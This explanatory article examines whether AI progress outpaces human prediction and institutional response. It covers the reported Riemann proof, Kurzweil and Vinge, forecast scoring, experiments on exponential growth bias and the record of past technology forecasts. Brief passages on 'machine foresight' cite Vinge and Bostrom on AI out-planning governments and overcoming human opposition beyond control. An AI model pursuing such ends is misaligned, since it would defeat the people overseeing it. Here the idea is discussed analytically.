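# Will AI capability gains outpace human ability to predict and respond to them? The arguments and the evidence

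## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) may improve faster than people can foresee, and faster than governments, companies and professions can act on what they do foresee. Writers on technology have argued something like this since the 1950s. The claim matters because laws and safety tests take time to prepare, and people who overestimate how much time they have may start too late. Whether it is right depends on several questions that its supporters and critics often treat as one.

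On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A day later, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the volunteer Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct. Few people had expected a proof so soon. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that days before the release, the central estimate on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, was that the problem would be solved in 2035, and that a month before that, the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050. Claude itself gave a 0.05% chance that an effort of this kind would succeed within 40 days, according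 to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Those dates somewhat exaggerate the surprise, though it was real. Many Metaculus users do not keep their forecasts current, so Mowshowitz assumes that the true expectation was a little earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026. There had also been hints. In August, Scientific American's *No, AI Didn't Just Solve the Thorniest Problem in Math* described how Claude quickly gave up on the hypothesis itself but made progress on a related question. The hypothesis is that all the interesting zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that, on the evening before the announcement, a dinner companion asked the computer scientist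 Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years off, and was told not to be sure of such things anymore.

### Three claims in one

The Riemann episode bears on only one of the three statements that make up the broad claim:

1. Misjudged speed. People, experts included, expect AI capabilities to grow more slowly than they do. A capability is what an AI system can do when someone tests or uses it, however few people use it.
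2. Slow response. Institutions act too late even when somebody saw the change coming. The time between a capability appearing and an effective response being in force is the response lag.
3. Machine foresight. AI systems come to predict events, and people's reactions to events, so much better than institutions do that they could out-plan them.

Any of these can be true while the others are false. For example, if everyone correctly forecasts a dangerous capability 18 months ahead, but the law to deal with it takes three years to pass and enforce, the law will still be 18 months late.

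A surprise can be harmless if its effects arrive slowly, and diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use, takes time. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Most forecasters underestimated how fast capabilities would improve, but most also correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. The Riemann proof left mathematicians in shock about their profession, but it didn't require emergency legislation. Häggström, a mathematician, still sees the proof as a warning of faster progress to come, because he thinks mathematical ability has a lot in common with the ability to do AI research.

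Machine foresight, an AI system's own ability to predict and plan, is also separate from people's ability to forecast AI progress. Perfect forecasts of AI progress would not protect an institution from a system that plans better than it does, just as a chess player can know exactly how strong the opponent is and still lose. But if most of what matters in politics and war is random, a better predictor gains little, even if people badly misjudged its arrival.

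### Who has made the claim

The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave the best-known account of why people would misjudge the speed of progress. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of progress with a "historical exponential" one. A quantity that grows linearly gains the same amount each period (1, 2, 3, 4, 5). A quantity that grows exponentially gains the same percentage each period, so it doubles at regular intervals (1, 2, 4, 8, 16). Kurzweil argues that even sophisticated commentators assume the present pace will continue, because a short stretch of an exponential curve looks nearly straight and people remember the most recent stretch best. He illustrates exponential growth with the story of the inventor of chess, who asks an emperor for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. Halfway across the board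 the emperor owes about 4 billion grains, the yield of one large field, and by the end he owes 18 million trillion.

Kurzweil also quantified the error. If the rate of progress doubles every decade, the world makes a century's worth of progress, measured at the 2001 rate, in 25 years, and about 20,000 years' worth in the twenty-first century. (These figures seem to apply the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade. Smooth doubling gives about 30 years and 15,000 years, which hardly changes the argument.) The harder problem is deciding what counts as progress. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, includes the complaint that Kurzweil cherry-picked his examples and left out the many technologies that did not follow his law. Kurzweil believed that a method such as shrinking transistors gives exponential growth until it exhausts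 its potential, and then another takes over. His law therefore holds only if a new method replaces each exhausted one.

*Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a dissertation in business administration, uses the example of a self-driving car that is 34% as capable as a human driver to show how linear thinking affects preparation. To a linear thinker, the car still has most of the way to go, but under exponential growth it is one tripling from parity. If the car went from 11% to 34% in the last two years, adding 23 points every two years would get it to 100% in nearly six years, whereas another tripling would get it there in two. Policy makers who think linearly would therefore believe they had nearly three times as long to prepare as they really had. Meikle's surveys only partly supported the theory. Participants underestimated what AI could already do, but their median dates for human-level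 AI were no later than those of experts.

The idea that machines will outthink people has a separate history. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave it its classic form at a NASA symposium. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that animals mostly adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests changes in the world itself. Humans can run "what if's" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would leave humans as far behind as humans left the animals, in "an exponential runaway beyond any hope of control". The argument works only if faster thinking is also correct, and Vinge recognized this problem. He doubted that a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. He therefore expected the profound change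 to come from better kinds of minds, not merely faster ones. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom later listed forecasting and strategic planning among the skills such a machine could use to overcome human opposition.

Vinge also held a strong version of slow response, in which better forecasting would not help. He wrote that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it", because automation gives such a large advantage that any country forbidding it would only ensure that someone else got it first.

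People who build AI systems or track them professionally took up the claim in 2025 and 2026. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), a survey that collects forecasts from AI experts, contrasts its results with AI company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). The great majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of those warnings. Company leaders have an interest in making their products sound important, but on Todd's scoring their predictions were only slightly too early. What they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

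Researchers have been revising their own forecasts. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reported in November on experts who think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. The same month, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, responded to an outside estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI itself. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) called this "very unexpected" and moved their forecasts for a fully automated AI researcher to 2027. The group had earlier overestimated the pace of progress. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described a very rapid takeoff. When Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) checked its measurable predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised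 to 75%. Forecasters can therefore overestimate the speed of AI progress as well as underestimate it, and the claim that AI outpaces prediction requires that they mostly underestimate it.

### Who disagrees

Opponents dispute different parts of the claim. Some argue that growth curves flatten, and Vinge himself described how hardware could stop improving once engineers could no longer automate the design work each new generation requires. Others say adoption is slow, so society has years to adjust after a capability first appears. A third group thinks the future is largely unpredictable for everyone, including machines. This is an argument against machine foresight, but if anything it supports the view that AI will keep surprising people. Still others expect institutions to adapt as they go, learning from early failures and using the new tools themselves, without needing to forecast much.

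A more recent objection is that the well-known curves measure the wrong thing. Many of them plot the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks an AI system can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do them. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated time horizons with data on how AI performs in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, a forecaster could predict the published curve correctly and still be badly wrong about how AI performs in real work.

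### Measuring growth and scoring forecasts

Researchers measure time horizons with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring AI systems. A benchmark is saturated when the top systems score near the maximum, and researchers can then hardly use it to tell a strong system from a stronger one.

Both the growth and the saturation affected the forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). In January 2026 the best AI model could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so the doubling time, which is how long an exponentially growing quantity takes to double, was a little over six months. Two doublings turn five hours into 20. Cotra allowed for some acceleration and guessed 24 hours for the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that the figure would be no more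 than about 40. In February a new model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, but the estimate was imprecise because the benchmark was nearly saturated, and its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. By early March Cotra expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year.

Small errors in estimating the doubling time lead to large errors in forecasts a few years out. If the horizon starts at five hours and doubles every six months, it reaches 20 hours after one year and 320 after three. If it doubles every four months, it reaches 40 hours after one year and 2,560 after three. Early growth is also easy to overlook. Discussing his own mistakes, Todd notes that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%, although it looks like a gain of only two points.

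A superforecaster is a person with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Those tournaments mostly ask geopolitical questions, so the record doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting AI. Calibration is the match between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A single event can't show whether a forecaster is well calibrated. For example, someone who gives each of ten unlikely breakthroughs a 10% chance should expect one of them to happen.

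The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25. Good calibration alone does not make a forecaster useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a person who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.21, while a person who always knew the next day's weather would score 0.

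These measures make the forecasters look less wrong about the Riemann proof than the headline dates did. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven problems. That forecast scores a respectable 0.16, because the score depends only on whether the event happened by the deadline, not on how early it came, which was 14 years. Looking only at the median can also mislead. In *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve …* (2024), Metaculus asked when AI would work alone and publish its solution in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer was December 2035, but the pooled forecast gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030.

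### What each kind of evidence can test

Whether people misjudge the speed of AI progress is the easiest part of the claim to test. Laboratory experiments can show that people misread exponential growth, because the experimenter draws the curve and knows the right answer, but they cannot show that AI grows exponentially. Old technology forecasts can show whether errors lean in one direction across many fields, as long as whoever compiles them does not pick only the memorable ones. Scored forecasts of AI test the claim directly, but the record is short and the questions are correlated, so a single surge in AI's mathematical ability can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. Measurements of AI capability provide the outcomes needed to score these forecasts. They can also show how steady a trend has been, though not when it will end.

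The useful evidence on slow response is about delays. Adoption data indicate how long a capability takes to have effects, and past cases of regulation and emergency action indicate how long institutions took to respond effectively. An institution is too slow when an effective response takes longer than the capability takes to have effects, regardless of what anyone predicted.

There is less evidence on machine foresight. Researchers can use theory to work out what power better prediction would bring and how much of the future is irreducible uncertainty, which no forecaster could remove with the information obtainable. For example, nobody can expect to average a Brier score better than 0.25 on tosses of a fair coin. Tests of AI forecasters compare today's systems with the best people on questions that resolve within months. Out-planning a government would also take secrecy, resources and the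 ability to act, which forecasting tests don't measure.

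## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth

Kurzweil's explanation of why AI would surprise people is that they extend a curve as a straight line. Since the 1970s, psychologists have been testing whether people do this. They call the tendency to underestimate where exponential growth leads "exponential growth bias". The economists Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman define it as "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively", and *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a review of research on epidemics, repeats their definition. But underestimating growth and reasoning linearly are different mistakes. Someone who predicts 250,000 cases of a disease when a million are coming has made a large underestimate, but the prediction may still be far from what a straight line would give. The experiments leave little doubt that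 people underestimate fast growth, but the evidence that they reason linearly is much weaker.

### Air pollution and the shrunken exponent

In 1975 the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of air pollution for 1970 to 1974, with values of 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148. Some participants had to guess the 1979 value by intuition, and others the year in which the index would reach 25,000. Each value is about 2.7 times the one before, so the index would pass 20,000 in 1979. Wagenaar and Sagaria counted 25,000 as the right answer for that year. Teichman and Zamir (2022) report in *Exponential Growth Bias and the Law* that in some versions of the task, 90% of participants guessed less than half the correct value and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth of it. Participants did no better when they saw a graph or when they estimated each of the five years in turn.

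Wagenaar and Sagaria modelled these guesses with a formula. A quantity that starts at P and grows at a rate r for t periods reaches P × (1 + r)^t. In their model, people understand that the quantity multiplies but shrink the exponent by a factor β, so they expect P × (1 + r)^(βt). An unbiased person has β = 1. (The full model also has a constant multiplier, equal to 1 or slightly more.) In a 1978 follow-up, *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, Wagenaar and Timmers reported that β was typically below 0.2. Someone with β = 0.2 continues the pollution series as though it grew by 22% a year instead of 172%, and guesses about 400 for 1979, which is less than the 613 given by a straight line through the last two figures. People who estimated year by year applied the same multiplier at every step, and Wagenaar and Timmers took this as evidence that they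 use "the correct rule but the wrong parameters".

The follow-up tested whether more data would help by giving 128 psychology students in Leiden 20 seconds per problem and showing them three, five or seven numbers from the same stretch of a curve. More numbers made the guesses worse. Students who saw only 3, 20 and 148 guessed about three times as high as those who saw 3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76 and 148, though still far too low. In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, Timmers and Wagenaar found a much smaller bias when the series was inverted so that the numbers fell instead of rising, and about a quarter of the people who saw numbers rather than graphs answered correctly. So people may find it easier to grasp that the price of a computation keeps halving than that the number of computations a dollar buys keeps doubling.

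Teichman and Zamir cite a critique by Hanjo Hamann, who showed that the numbers in the original experiment did not follow a true exponential function. Hamann also objected that air pollution need not grow exponentially, so participants could reasonably have expected something else. Teichman and Zamir think the many later studies still hold, and most of those avoid the problem by stating the growth rate. Hamann's second objection still matters for AI, because a person who expects growth to slow hasn't necessarily misperceived anything.

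### How linear is the error?

The economists Levy and Tasoff thought the β model was wrong in several ways. It implies that people get even the first year's interest wrong, before any compounding has happened. It also predicts that people overestimate what remains of something that shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, but Levy and Tasoff found that they underestimate it. For example, a sum that loses 10% a year keeps 59% of its value after five years, but someone thinking linearly would say 50%. Finally, no value of β produces a straight line, which is what many people seem to have in mind.

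*Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (Levy and Tasoff, 2012) proposes that people's expectations mix exponential and linear growth. In this model, people act as though a fraction α of the interest earns further interest and the rest earns none. They expect a principal P at interest rate r to grow to P × [(1 + αr)^t + (1 − α)rt] after t periods, which is correct if α = 1 and linear if α = 0. Levy and Tasoff paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers to financial questions and let them use any tools they liked. About a third had an α of zero. The median was 0.53, and 96% were below 1.

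Other studies found a similar or larger share of linear thinkers. Fabian Christandl and Detlef Fetchenhauer, whose work Teichman and Zamir summarize, asked people to describe their reasoning. About a third had only multiplied the growth rate by the number of periods. Others had also added something for compounding, often too little, and some had guessed. In McKenzie and Liersch's *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), a majority of participants expected savings to grow linearly over 40 years.

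A third possibility is that people imagine a curve that bends upward but not steeply enough. Jones (1984) argued in *Perception of inflation* that polynomials, such as quadratic curves, fit people's guesses better than a shrunken exponent does. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots for *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated noisy exponential trends, and the pattern of their errors suggested that they sometimes mistook exponential curves for quadratic ones.

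### A disease that grows by 26% a day

An experiment from the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic allows a direct comparison of these descriptions. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked students at Swiss universities, excluding those in science and engineering, to solve a problem without a calculator. A country has 974 cases of a disease, and the number grows by 26% a day. How many cases will there be in 30 days? The answer is 974 × 1.26^30, or about 999,000. A linear thinker would add the first day's increase of 253 cases to 974 thirty times and get about 8,600.

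Another group of students got the same problem worded as cases doubling every three days. Both groups also answered a version with slower growth (9% a day, or doubling every eight days) and estimated how many cases the country would avoid by moving from fast growth to slow.

| | Correct answer | Linear belief | Median, growth rate | Median, doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases after 30 days, fast growth | 999,000 | 8,600 | 15,000 | 256,000 |
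| Cases after 30 days, slow growth | 13,000 | 3,600 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| Cases avoided by slowing growth | 986,000 | 5,000 | 8,600 | 82,000 |

For the fast-growing disease, the growth-rate median of 15,000 implies a β of about 0.39, as though cases grew by 9.5% a day. The doubling-time median of 256,000 implies a β of 0.80, or growth of 20% a day. Levy and Tasoff's formula, with daily compounding, gives an α of about 0.31 for the first median and 0.78 for the second.

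Whether 15,000 counts as linear thinking depends partly on the formula. Schonger and Sele use a simpler one, in which a belief is α times the correct answer plus (1 − α) times the linear one. On that formula, the α for 15,000 is below 0.01, so the median student is almost perfectly linear. In both models, the bias is greater when growth is faster. At 9% growth, the median answer of 5,000 implies a β of 0.63 and, in Levy and Tasoff's formula, an α of about 0.5.

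Giving students a doubling time instead of a growth rate made a large difference. With slow growth, the bias nearly vanished. The median answer was slightly too high, and only 41% of students answered too low, compared with 65% of those who saw the growth rate. With fast growth, 67% still answered too low, compared with 90%. This may be partly because the arithmetic is easier. People can work out ten doublings in their heads, or remember that ten doublings multiply a number by about a thousand. Dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate gives roughly the doubling time, so 9% a day means doubling about every eight days.

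Most of the students knew about the bias. When asked how the others had done on the fast-growth problem, 83% of the growth-rate group and 91% of the doubling-time group thought most answers were too low. But people can know that others underestimate growth and still not correct their own estimates. Levy and Tasoff measured people's awareness of their own errors by offering to sell them the right answers to financial questions. Errors cost the subjects $13.94 on average, but they would pay only $5.76 to avoid them.

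The strongest evidence that people don't judge exponential growth linearly comes from two more groups of students in the same Swiss experiment. Schonger and Sele (2020), in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, asked them how long it would take to reach a million cases. At 26% a day, a linear thinker should answer about 3,900 days, or nearly 11 years. The median answer was 30 days, which is correct, whether the students saw a growth rate or a doubling time. At 9% a day, the correct answer is 80 days and the medians were 90 and 80. The question does reveal that the disease will reach a million cases. Still, AI forecasters often face questions of this form, such as when a system will reach some level of ability, and ordinary intuition did best on this form.

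Students made the largest errors when judging the effect of slowing the disease. When asked how many cases this would avoid, 94% of the growth-rate group and 87% of the doubling-time group guessed too low. Most students' guesses were lower than the difference between their own estimates for fast and slow growth, so misjudging each curve does not fully explain the mistake. When asked how much time slowing the disease would gain, the growth-rate group gave a median answer of 60 days and the doubling-time group gave the correct answer of 50. A government may therefore value a policy that slows something down much less if it estimates what the policy would prevent than if it estimates the time it would gain.

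### Savings, debt and the pandemic

The bias also seems to affect how people handle their own money, even though they have more time and help with it than with a laboratory puzzle. Stango and Zinman examined American household surveys from 1977 and 1983, which included a question that reveals the bias. According to Levy and Tasoff's summary of the results, more biased households had more short-term debt relative to income, held less of their wealth in stocks and had a lower net worth. In Levy and Tasoff's own sample, complete accuracy was associated with 62% higher savings than complete bias, after they controlled for income, education and age.

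These are correlations, and people who are careless with percentages may be careless with money in other ways. Teichman and Zamir describe a field experiment in rural China that comes closer to showing a cause. In it, teaching people about compound interest led them to contribute much more to their pensions.

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans in late March 2020 to estimate the number of US coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average estimates were close to a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 46%. Participants were recalling recent news, so the task measured their memory of growth rather than their ability to predict it. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals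 did, which suggests that political leanings had some influence too.

Lammers and colleagues then showed that the misperception affected people's support for restrictions. Some participants read a three-sentence warning that many people wrongly imagine linear growth, and that the number of cases was doubling every three days. They made more accurate estimates and supported social distancing more than participants who read no warning. In another study, everyone learned the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. Those who worked it out in five three-day steps gave final estimates 173% higher than those who predicted day 15 directly, and they were also more willing to accept restrictions.

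### What reduces the bias

Estimating in steps helped the American participants, although estimating year by year had not helped Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants in 1975. This is probably because the earlier participants had to work out the growth rate themselves, and repeated a rate that was too low at every step. The American participants knew the doubling time, and each step was one doubling long, so they only had to keep multiplying by two.

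Other, more obvious remedies have failed. In the studies that Teichman and Zamir review, raising the maximum reward for accuracy from $15 to $75 had no effect. People who had to calculate their answers, with a calculator or pencil and paper, did no better than people who were not allowed to. A calculator doesn't help someone who enters the wrong calculation. Levy and Tasoff showed some participants a graph of $100 growing at the relevant interest rate, but this made no difference either.

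Practice with quick feedback works much better. In one experiment, people predicted the next number in a series 100 times, learned the right answer after each attempt, and became very accurate. When they had to predict two steps ahead before getting feedback, their errors were about ten times as large, though still small. Living through exponential growth may also help, since Israelis who had experienced hyperinflation judged inflation problems better than Canadians did. Formal education has had mixed results. Advanced students of economics and business still showed the bias, though less of it, and a meta-analysis of financial education found almost no lasting effect on behavior.

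Ciccione and colleagues found that people judged exponential growth on graphs better when they knew more mathematics, when they saw a clean curve instead of scattered points, and when the graph used a logarithmic scale. Each step up a logarithmic axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, so steady exponential growth looks like a straight line, which people are good at extending.

### Studies of AI

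Most of this research concerns money, pollution or disease. Meikle's dissertation, a set of six online studies of Americans, is the main attempt to apply it to AI. One study, with 455 participants, replicated the basic finding that people underestimate exponential growth. Participants imagined depositing a dollar at one of six interest rates and guessed what it would be worth later. At 10% a year for 20 years, 61% guessed too low, and at 50% nearly everyone did. Computing power has grown at rates closer to 50% than to 10%.

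It is less clear whether this makes people underestimate AI. In September 2017 Meikle asked 213 people when computers would manage various tasks, four of which Meikle classed as already done. The median answer was 2020 for beating a person at matching images, beating a professional at poker and checking legal documents for errors, and 2030 for correctly identifying types of cancer. Between 5% and 15% of participants, depending on the task, answered "never". Many participants evidently didn't know what computers could already do, but this doesn't show that they misjudged exponential growth, because nobody had shown them a growth curve. Some of Meikle's dates are also debatable. Meikle classed identifying cancer as done in 2016, apparently because of a television report about IBM's Watson system, but a participant could reasonably have thought that computers could not yet do it reliably in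 hospitals.

The test of future expectations went against Meikle's hypothesis. If exponential growth bias makes ordinary people expect AI too late, they should give later dates than experts, who know the field's growth rates. Meikle asked 388 people questions from two earlier expert surveys. About half gave dates for machines able to do most human jobs, and the rest gave dates for a computer that could pass for human in an hour's typed conversation.

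| | Lay people, 2017 | Experts, 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of machines able to do most jobs | 2040 | 2045 |
| 90% chance of machines able to do most jobs | 2055 | 2075 |
| 50% chance of passing the conversation test | 2030 | 2040 |
| 90% chance of passing the conversation test | 2050 | 2075 |

The lay people expected both things earlier than the experts did. The comparison is imperfect, because the experts answered four to eight years before the lay people and had not seen the progress in between. Also, only 21 experts answered the survey about conversation. Meikle acknowledges that the experts may have been the more biased group, because people who work on a problem every day can become preoccupied with the obstacles. But the study does not support the idea that ordinary people expect AI late because they cannot follow an exponential curve. Its results fit better with those of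 the Swiss students, who were good at estimating when things would happen.

### Accepting the growth rate and rejecting the conclusion

Meikle tested a second explanation, motivated reasoning, which is the tendency to reach the conclusions one would like to be true. In this account, people can follow the curve correctly but are reluctant to accept the outcome it implies.

In one experiment, 802 people first chose how much more intelligent humans are than computers (or the reverse), and then how fast computers improve each year. Meikle calculated what those two answers implied about intelligence in 50 years and asked participants whether they agreed with the result. For example, if someone said that humans were 1,000 times more intelligent and that computers improved by 50% a year, their answers implied that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans after 50 years.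 Half the participants answered the same questions about chimpanzees instead of humans.

Rejecting such a conclusion can be sensible, because choosing a growth rate for this year does not commit anyone to it for 50 years. The comparison with chimpanzees addresses this objection, since doubts about the arithmetic or about whether growth will continue should apply equally to both species. On a seven-point scale, average agreement was 4.29 with the conclusion about humans and 4.54 with the one about chimpanzees. Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89. People were therefore more reluctant to accept that machines would overtake their own species, but the difference was small and the average answer was still on the side of agreement.

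Two other experiments varied the consequences instead. Meikle asked 639 people whether they agreed with predictions such as that computers would be able to do most human tasks by 2060. Agreement averaged 4.16 for the bare prediction, 4.15 when it added that people would be free to pursue their passions, and 3.66 when it added that there would be mass unemployment. In the other experiment, 909 people were more willing to believe that machines would help with nearly all jobs and bring prosperity (4.09) than that they would replace people and bring poverty (3.48). Some of this gap may reflect people's views about economics rather than wishful thinking, since someone can consistently expect very capable machines without expecting mass unemployment. Meikle also predicted that faster growth would make people resist bad consequences more strongly, but did not find this effect.

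A shorter article in a psychology journal, Meikle and Bonner's *Unaware and Unaccepting*, followed in 2024 and reported two experiments with several hundred Americans. According to the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, they again found that people reject the unwelcome implications of growth rates, even rates they predicted themselves. Meikle illustrated the bias to the university's news service with a penny that doubles 64 times, and put the result at more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much.

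The effects in these experiments are small, but they may be larger outside the laboratory. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory*, an essay on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, argues that such biases have the most influence where direct evidence is thin, as it is for the future effects of AI, and that they compound over a long chain of reasoning. Motivated reasoning can also make forecasts earlier, because people who hope for rapid progress, or have built careers on warning about it, have a reason to expect it sooner.

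### From the laboratory to AI forecasts

In most of these experiments, the researcher tells participants the growth rate, promises that it will continue and forbids calculation. Professional AI forecasters have ample time and software, but no guarantee about the rate or how long it will last. Meikle concedes that people can calculate growth for real technologies, and gives an example. By Meikle's account, biochemists who had transcribed one ten-thousandth of the human genome in a year aimed to finish within 15 years. At a constant pace they would have needed thousands of years, but they counted on computers improving exponentially and finished in 13.

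How much linear thinking would matter also depends on how far ahead one looks. If a five-hour time horizon doubles every six months, a linear thinker adds five hours every half-year and expects 15 hours instead of 20 after one year, and 35 instead of 320 after three. A forecaster who calculates exponential growth correctly but mistakes a four-month doubling time for a six-month one expects half the true figure after one year and an eighth of it after three. Misjudging the rate is therefore the worse mistake over one year, and the two are about equally bad over three. Cotra's forecast for 2026 looked far too low within two months, even though it had calculated the doubling correctly.

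So exponential growth bias is a poor explanation for the errors of people who plot AI trends professionally, but a better one for everyone else's. Ministers, managers and voters mostly hear about growth in passing and judge it intuitively, much like the Swiss students, many of whom were studying law or medicine and may become ministers or managers themselves. Teichman and Zamir blame the bias for slow government responses to COVID-19 and want officials to rely on mathematical models and structured procedures instead of intuition. Presenting growth as a doubling time could also help, since the Swiss students misjudged it least in that form. Researchers who measure AI time horizons already report growth this way.

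## How past technology forecasts turned out

People were forecasting new technologies long before AI was an industry, and many of their target dates have passed. Researchers have scored several large collections of these forecasts.

### Scoring old predictions

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered "very likely" by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or better, where 2 meant a good prediction that had come true. About 45% met this standard. The experts gave some of their best ratings to cheap worldwide communication and the business use of computers, and some of their worst to human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives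 for mining. About 80% of the forecasts in computing and communications were accurate, compared with fewer than half in the other fields. Albright thinks this is because steady trends in the capability and cost of computers were already visible in 1967.

Kahn and Wiener expected to do much better than 45%. They wrote that they would "probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of the estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, concludes that they probably expected at least 90 of the 100 innovations by 2000. If so, they were far more overconfident than untrained people answering general knowledge questions.

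Carie Mullins's larger 2012 review for the US Department of Defense collected 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the analysts were able to check 1,055. A related article, *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* by Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), found that only two of the nine forecast features it tested had a significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

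*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that Fye and colleagues counted a forecast's timing as correct if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. An event predicted ten years ahead could be three years early or late, and one predicted 20 years ahead could be six. On this rule, 38% to 39% of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer ones did, despite their wider margin for error.

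Kott and Perconti got a very different result with a sample of 81 forecasts of military technology for 2020. The forecasts came from five sources published in the 1990s, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior army scientists judged the forecasts, giving partial credit where a technology did some of what the forecaster had described. The average score was 0.76. Forecasts about sensing, communications and other information technologies averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and armor averaged 0.65.

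Much of the gap between 14% and 76% probably comes from differences in scoring. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as available if anyone in the world had tested a complete system, put one on sale or used one experimentally by 2020. They did not mark a forecast down if the technology arrived early. If someone in 1995 predicted a weapon for 2020 and it was ready in 2005, Kott and Perconti would count the forecast as correct, but Fye and colleagues would count it as wrong because the weapon came 15 years early.

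### What hit rates leave out

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review of this research for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser concludes that it is difficult to learn much from old forecasts. Many are too vague to score. A 1980 forecast that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check, but a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 depends on what counts as reliable. Even for precise forecasts, the necessary data may be missing or contradictory. Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can measure their calibration, and they had little reason to try hard because hardly anyone planned to check the results.

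Hit rates also depend on how difficult the forecasts were, since anyone can score 100% by predicting only things that are nearly certain. A fair test would compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people taken at the same time, but those polls seldom exist. Mullins compared forecasts with random guesses instead, and six of the eight forecasting methods did significantly better than chance. Muehlhauser does not find this comparison convincing, because guessing the year of an invention has no obvious probability of success, unlike guessing a coin toss.

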